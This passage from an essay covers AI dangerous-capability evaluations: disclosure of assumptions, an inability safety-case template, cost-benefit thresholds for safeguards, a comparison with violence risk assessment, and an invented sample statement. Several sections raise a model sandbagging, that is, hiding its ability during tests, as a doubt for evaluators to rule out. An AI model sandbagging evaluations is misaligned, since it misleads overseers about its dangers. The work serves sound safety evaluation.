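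Barnett and Thiergart want developers to disclose their assumptions as well. For an existing model, they list three: that the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, chosen valid proxy tasks and drawn out enough of the model's ability.

They list seven more for claims about future models. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop before the danger arises. This could fail if a single underlying improvement produced the warning sign and the dangerous ability at the same time.

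Under their proposal, developers would justify the assumptions and publish them unless doing so would alert attackers to new methods. Outside experts would review the assumptions. A developer whose justifications were inadequate would have to halt development. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

Barnett and Thiergart think that some of the assumptions can't currently be justified at all for AI systems that act on their own. Under the last requirement, a regulator who agreed with them would have to stop much of the work on such systems. People who want a halt may welcome this, but others will reject the whole proposal because of it. A regulator could instead adopt only Barnett and Thiergart's disclosure rule, which says that without justified assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests.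 A developer with unsupported assumptions could then say "the model failed these forty tasks" but not "the model can't help an attacker".

### The inability argument in full

The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues shows what a complete negative claim looks like. It starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable hacking risk and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Some steps split a claim into parts, such as known and new kinds of attack. Others replace an untestable claim with a testable one, such as one about the model's score on a set of tasks. Most steps have a "side-claim", an assumption that makes the step valid, and many have "defeaters", reasons the step might fail.

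| Step | What the developer must show | Doubts to answer |
|---|---|---|
| From hacking risk to kinds of attack | The model can't add much to known attacks, and monitoring would catch new ones | Harm might spread faster than the developer can respond, and the developer may be reluctant to withdraw a product |
| From known attacks to scenarios | The scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, include the easiest ways to do serious harm | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
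| From scenarios to tasks | The tasks predict real skill, and the threshold separates amateurs from apprentices | Separate scores may not capture what the skills can do in combination |
| From tasks to results | The model scored below the threshold in every relevant set-up, and the evaluators drew out its ability | Attackers may have better techniques or private training data, or the model may be sandbagging |

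The second step saves a great deal of work because it lets the developer assume that a model that can't help with the easiest attacks can't help with harder ones either. This assumption seems reasonable for people, but models are less predictable. A model might fail at an attack that people find easy and succeed at one they find hard, so a developer could include a few harder scenarios as a check.

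The last step requires more than one set-up because an attacker can use a model in different ways. An amateur might ask it questions in a chat window, while someone with more technical skill might build an automated agent around it. The amount of elicitation should also match the attacker's skill. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort for scenarios with unskilled attackers, but want the best available methods when the attackers are skilled.

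The template uses a safety margin to account for advantages that evaluators can't test for. Attackers may have a better private scaffold, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train a stolen model on. The template suggests a threshold "sufficiently conservative" that some extra real-world performance wouldn't make the model dangerous, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

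A margin works for errors that lower a score by a limited amount. If better tools would let the model solve three more of the forty hacking tasks, setting the alarm at 16 for a threshold of 20 leaves enough room. But if the tasks measure the wrong skill, a dangerous model might solve only five of them, and a model that hides its ability could score arbitrarily low. A developer therefore needs separate evidence that the tasks measure the right skill and that the model isn't hiding its ability, and shouldn't cite the margin as evidence of either.

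Few decision-makers will read an argument of this length. The list of doubts may be the most useful part for them, because they can use it to decide which questions to ask. An official who reads that a model "lacks the ability to help attackers" could ask which attackers the evaluators considered and what evidence they have that the model wasn't sandbagging.

### When is a negative result enough to act on?

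Even a perfectly worded result doesn't tell an official what to do, because that also depends on the costs. If a safeguard would prevent the whole loss, skipping it is justified when

chance that the model is dangerous × loss if it is < cost of the safeguard

The chance is the probability that the model is dangerous, given the negative result. The loss is an average over all possible outcomes of releasing a dangerous model without protections, including the possibility that nobody misuses it.

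Suppose a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking would cost $10 million, including computing, delays and honest customers turned away. If the model is dangerous, there is a 5% chance that someone uses it for an attack that does $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $500 million. The filter is then worth its cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2% ($10 million / $500 million).

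A negative result from the test that cuts the odds of danger to a third lowers a 2% chance of danger to 0.7% and a 40% chance to 18%. Without the filter, the expected loss is about $3.4 million in the first case and $91 million in the second, so the developer can reasonably skip the filter only in the first. If the filter would prevent only half the loss, the developer should halve both figures, but the decisions don't change.

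A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide whether a test is worth running. With a prior of 40%, the developer should install the filter whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing for this decision. With a prior of 5%, the developer would install the filter without a test, at a cost of $10 million. If the developer instead runs the test (70% sensitivity, 90% specificity) and installs the filter only after a positive result, the average cost is $8.8 million, of which $7.5 million is losses from dangerous models the test misses and $1.3 million is filters. The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than the $1.2 million it saves.

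These figures don't account for who bears the loss. The developer pays for the filter, but most of the damage from an attack would fall on other people. If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of the loss, it would count $50 million instead of $500 million and skip the filter at any chance of danger below 20%, so it would release the model unprotected even at 18%. This is a strong reason for a regulator to set the loss figure, or at least to see it.

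When the possible harm is very grave and the safeguard is cheap, a negative result can hardly ever justify going without the safeguard. If the average loss were $50 billion, the filter would be worth $10 million unless the chance of danger was below 0.02%. To get that low from a prior of 2%, the developer would need a test with a likelihood ratio of about 1/100. At 90% specificity, that means a sensitivity of about 99.1%. To demonstrate that sensitivity with 95% confidence, the test would have to flag about 340 capable models without missing one, which is more than any developer has to test. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 makes sense on this reasoning, because it expected its new safeguards to block only a narrow range of requests and so didn't need to believe that the danger was likely before adopting them.

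### The cost of false alarms

Every developer would install every safeguard if caution had no drawbacks. Violence researchers have had to take those drawbacks seriously because a false alarm can put someone in a locked ward. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* uses the "number needed to detain", the number of people a hospital would have to hold to prevent one from being violent. It equals 1 divided by the positive predictive value. For the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, with a sensitivity of 73%, a specificity of 63% and a base rate of 10%, the number is between five and six, compared with ten if people were picked at random. It would be much higher for killings alone because they are so rare.

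The article compares these five or six detentions with heart surgery, where doctors perform 53 bypass operations to prevent one death over five years. Detention may look efficient by that standard, but heart patients choose surgery, whereas people detained in hospital lose their liberty, and most of them would have harmed no one.

Mossman and Hart (1993), in *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, tried to find out how people weigh the two kinds of mistake. In two pilot studies, they asked whether people would rather spend three days in hospital against their will or be the victim of an attacker with a knife. Most chose the hospital, but a substantial minority chose the attack. Decision theory can turn such preferences into a threshold:

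chance of violence at which to detain = harm of needless detention / (harm of needless detention + harm of a missed attack)

Someone who thinks an attack is nine times as bad as three days in hospital should support detention when the chance of violence is above 10%, while someone who would rather be attacked than detained should require a chance above 50%. Mossman and Hart found that preferences varied too widely for any single threshold to satisfy everyone. They also concluded that these preferences implied strict limits on detention, under which hospitals would release a large share of potentially violent people.

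Needlessly restricting an AI model is a less serious wrong than needlessly locking someone up, and the developer can remove the safeguard later, so it is reasonable to act on a smaller chance of danger. But a needless safeguard can still do harm. A filter against hacking also blocks people who want to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and some of those flaws may then stay open to attackers.

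The number of false alarms depends on the base rate, as it does in medical testing. If 2% of models are dangerous, a test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags eight models for every dangerous one it catches. If 40% are dangerous, it flags about 1.2. As models become more capable, more of them will be dangerous, so a smaller share of precautions will be unnecessary.

Clinicians and AI developers also face different pressures. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* points out that missed violence is visible and leads to hostile inquiries into the staff, while needless detention harms the patients. Clinicians thus have a personal reason to be too cautious. An AI developer's position is closer to the reverse. It notices at once when a safeguard delays a product or annoys customers, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a danger it missed. Lawsuits and bad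 publicity reduce this difference but probably don't remove it. An official should therefore be more suspicious of a "low risk" finding from a developer than of one from a clinician.

### A model statement

A good statement lets readers replace the developer's judgements with their own. Suppose the developer with forty hacking tasks starts with a prior of 10% that the model is dangerous, and has shown that the test catches at least 90% of capable models and clears 90% of the others. A negative result lowers the chance of danger to about 1.2%. With the costs above, the expected loss is about $6 million, so the developer can skip the $10 million filter. An official who thought the prior should have been 20% would get a 2.7% chance of danger and an expected loss of about $14 million, and would require the filter. The official can work this out only if the developer publishes the prior and the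 test's error rates separately from the conclusion.

The statement below is invented. Its upper limit comes from Wilson's formula, with 12 successes in forty tasks.

> Version 4.1 of the model, as saved on 12 January, did not reach the threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The threshold is 20 of 40 tasks, the level of an apprentice security professional, and the alarm is set at 16. The model solved 12. The 95% range for the share of similar tasks it could solve runs up to 45%, or 18 in 40, which is above the alarm but below the threshold. The evaluators switched off the model's safeguards, gave it ten attempts at each task with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and reran the tasks it had failed for trivial reasons. The last doubling of the token budget did not raise the score. The same procedure flagged all 30 of the models known to have this ability, so it probably catches at least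 90% of them. It cleared 45 of 50 models known to lack the ability. The developer put the chance that this model is dangerous at 10% before the test and now puts it at 1.2%, or about 12 in 1,000 models with the same prior and the same result. This conclusion assumes that the tasks predict success in real attacks, that attackers don't have much better tools than the evaluators, and that the model was not hiding its ability. The first assumption relies on the opinion of five experts, one of whom disagreed. The third is supported by the fact that training the model on correct solutions to similar tasks did not raise its score. The test did not cover attacks on industrial control systems or help for insiders who already have access to a network. The developer will withdraw this conclusion if any team gets this version to solve 20 of the tasks under the same conditions. The conclusion expires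 on 12 April, or earlier if the developer trains the model further, gives it new tools or publishes its weights. It does not apply to later versions.
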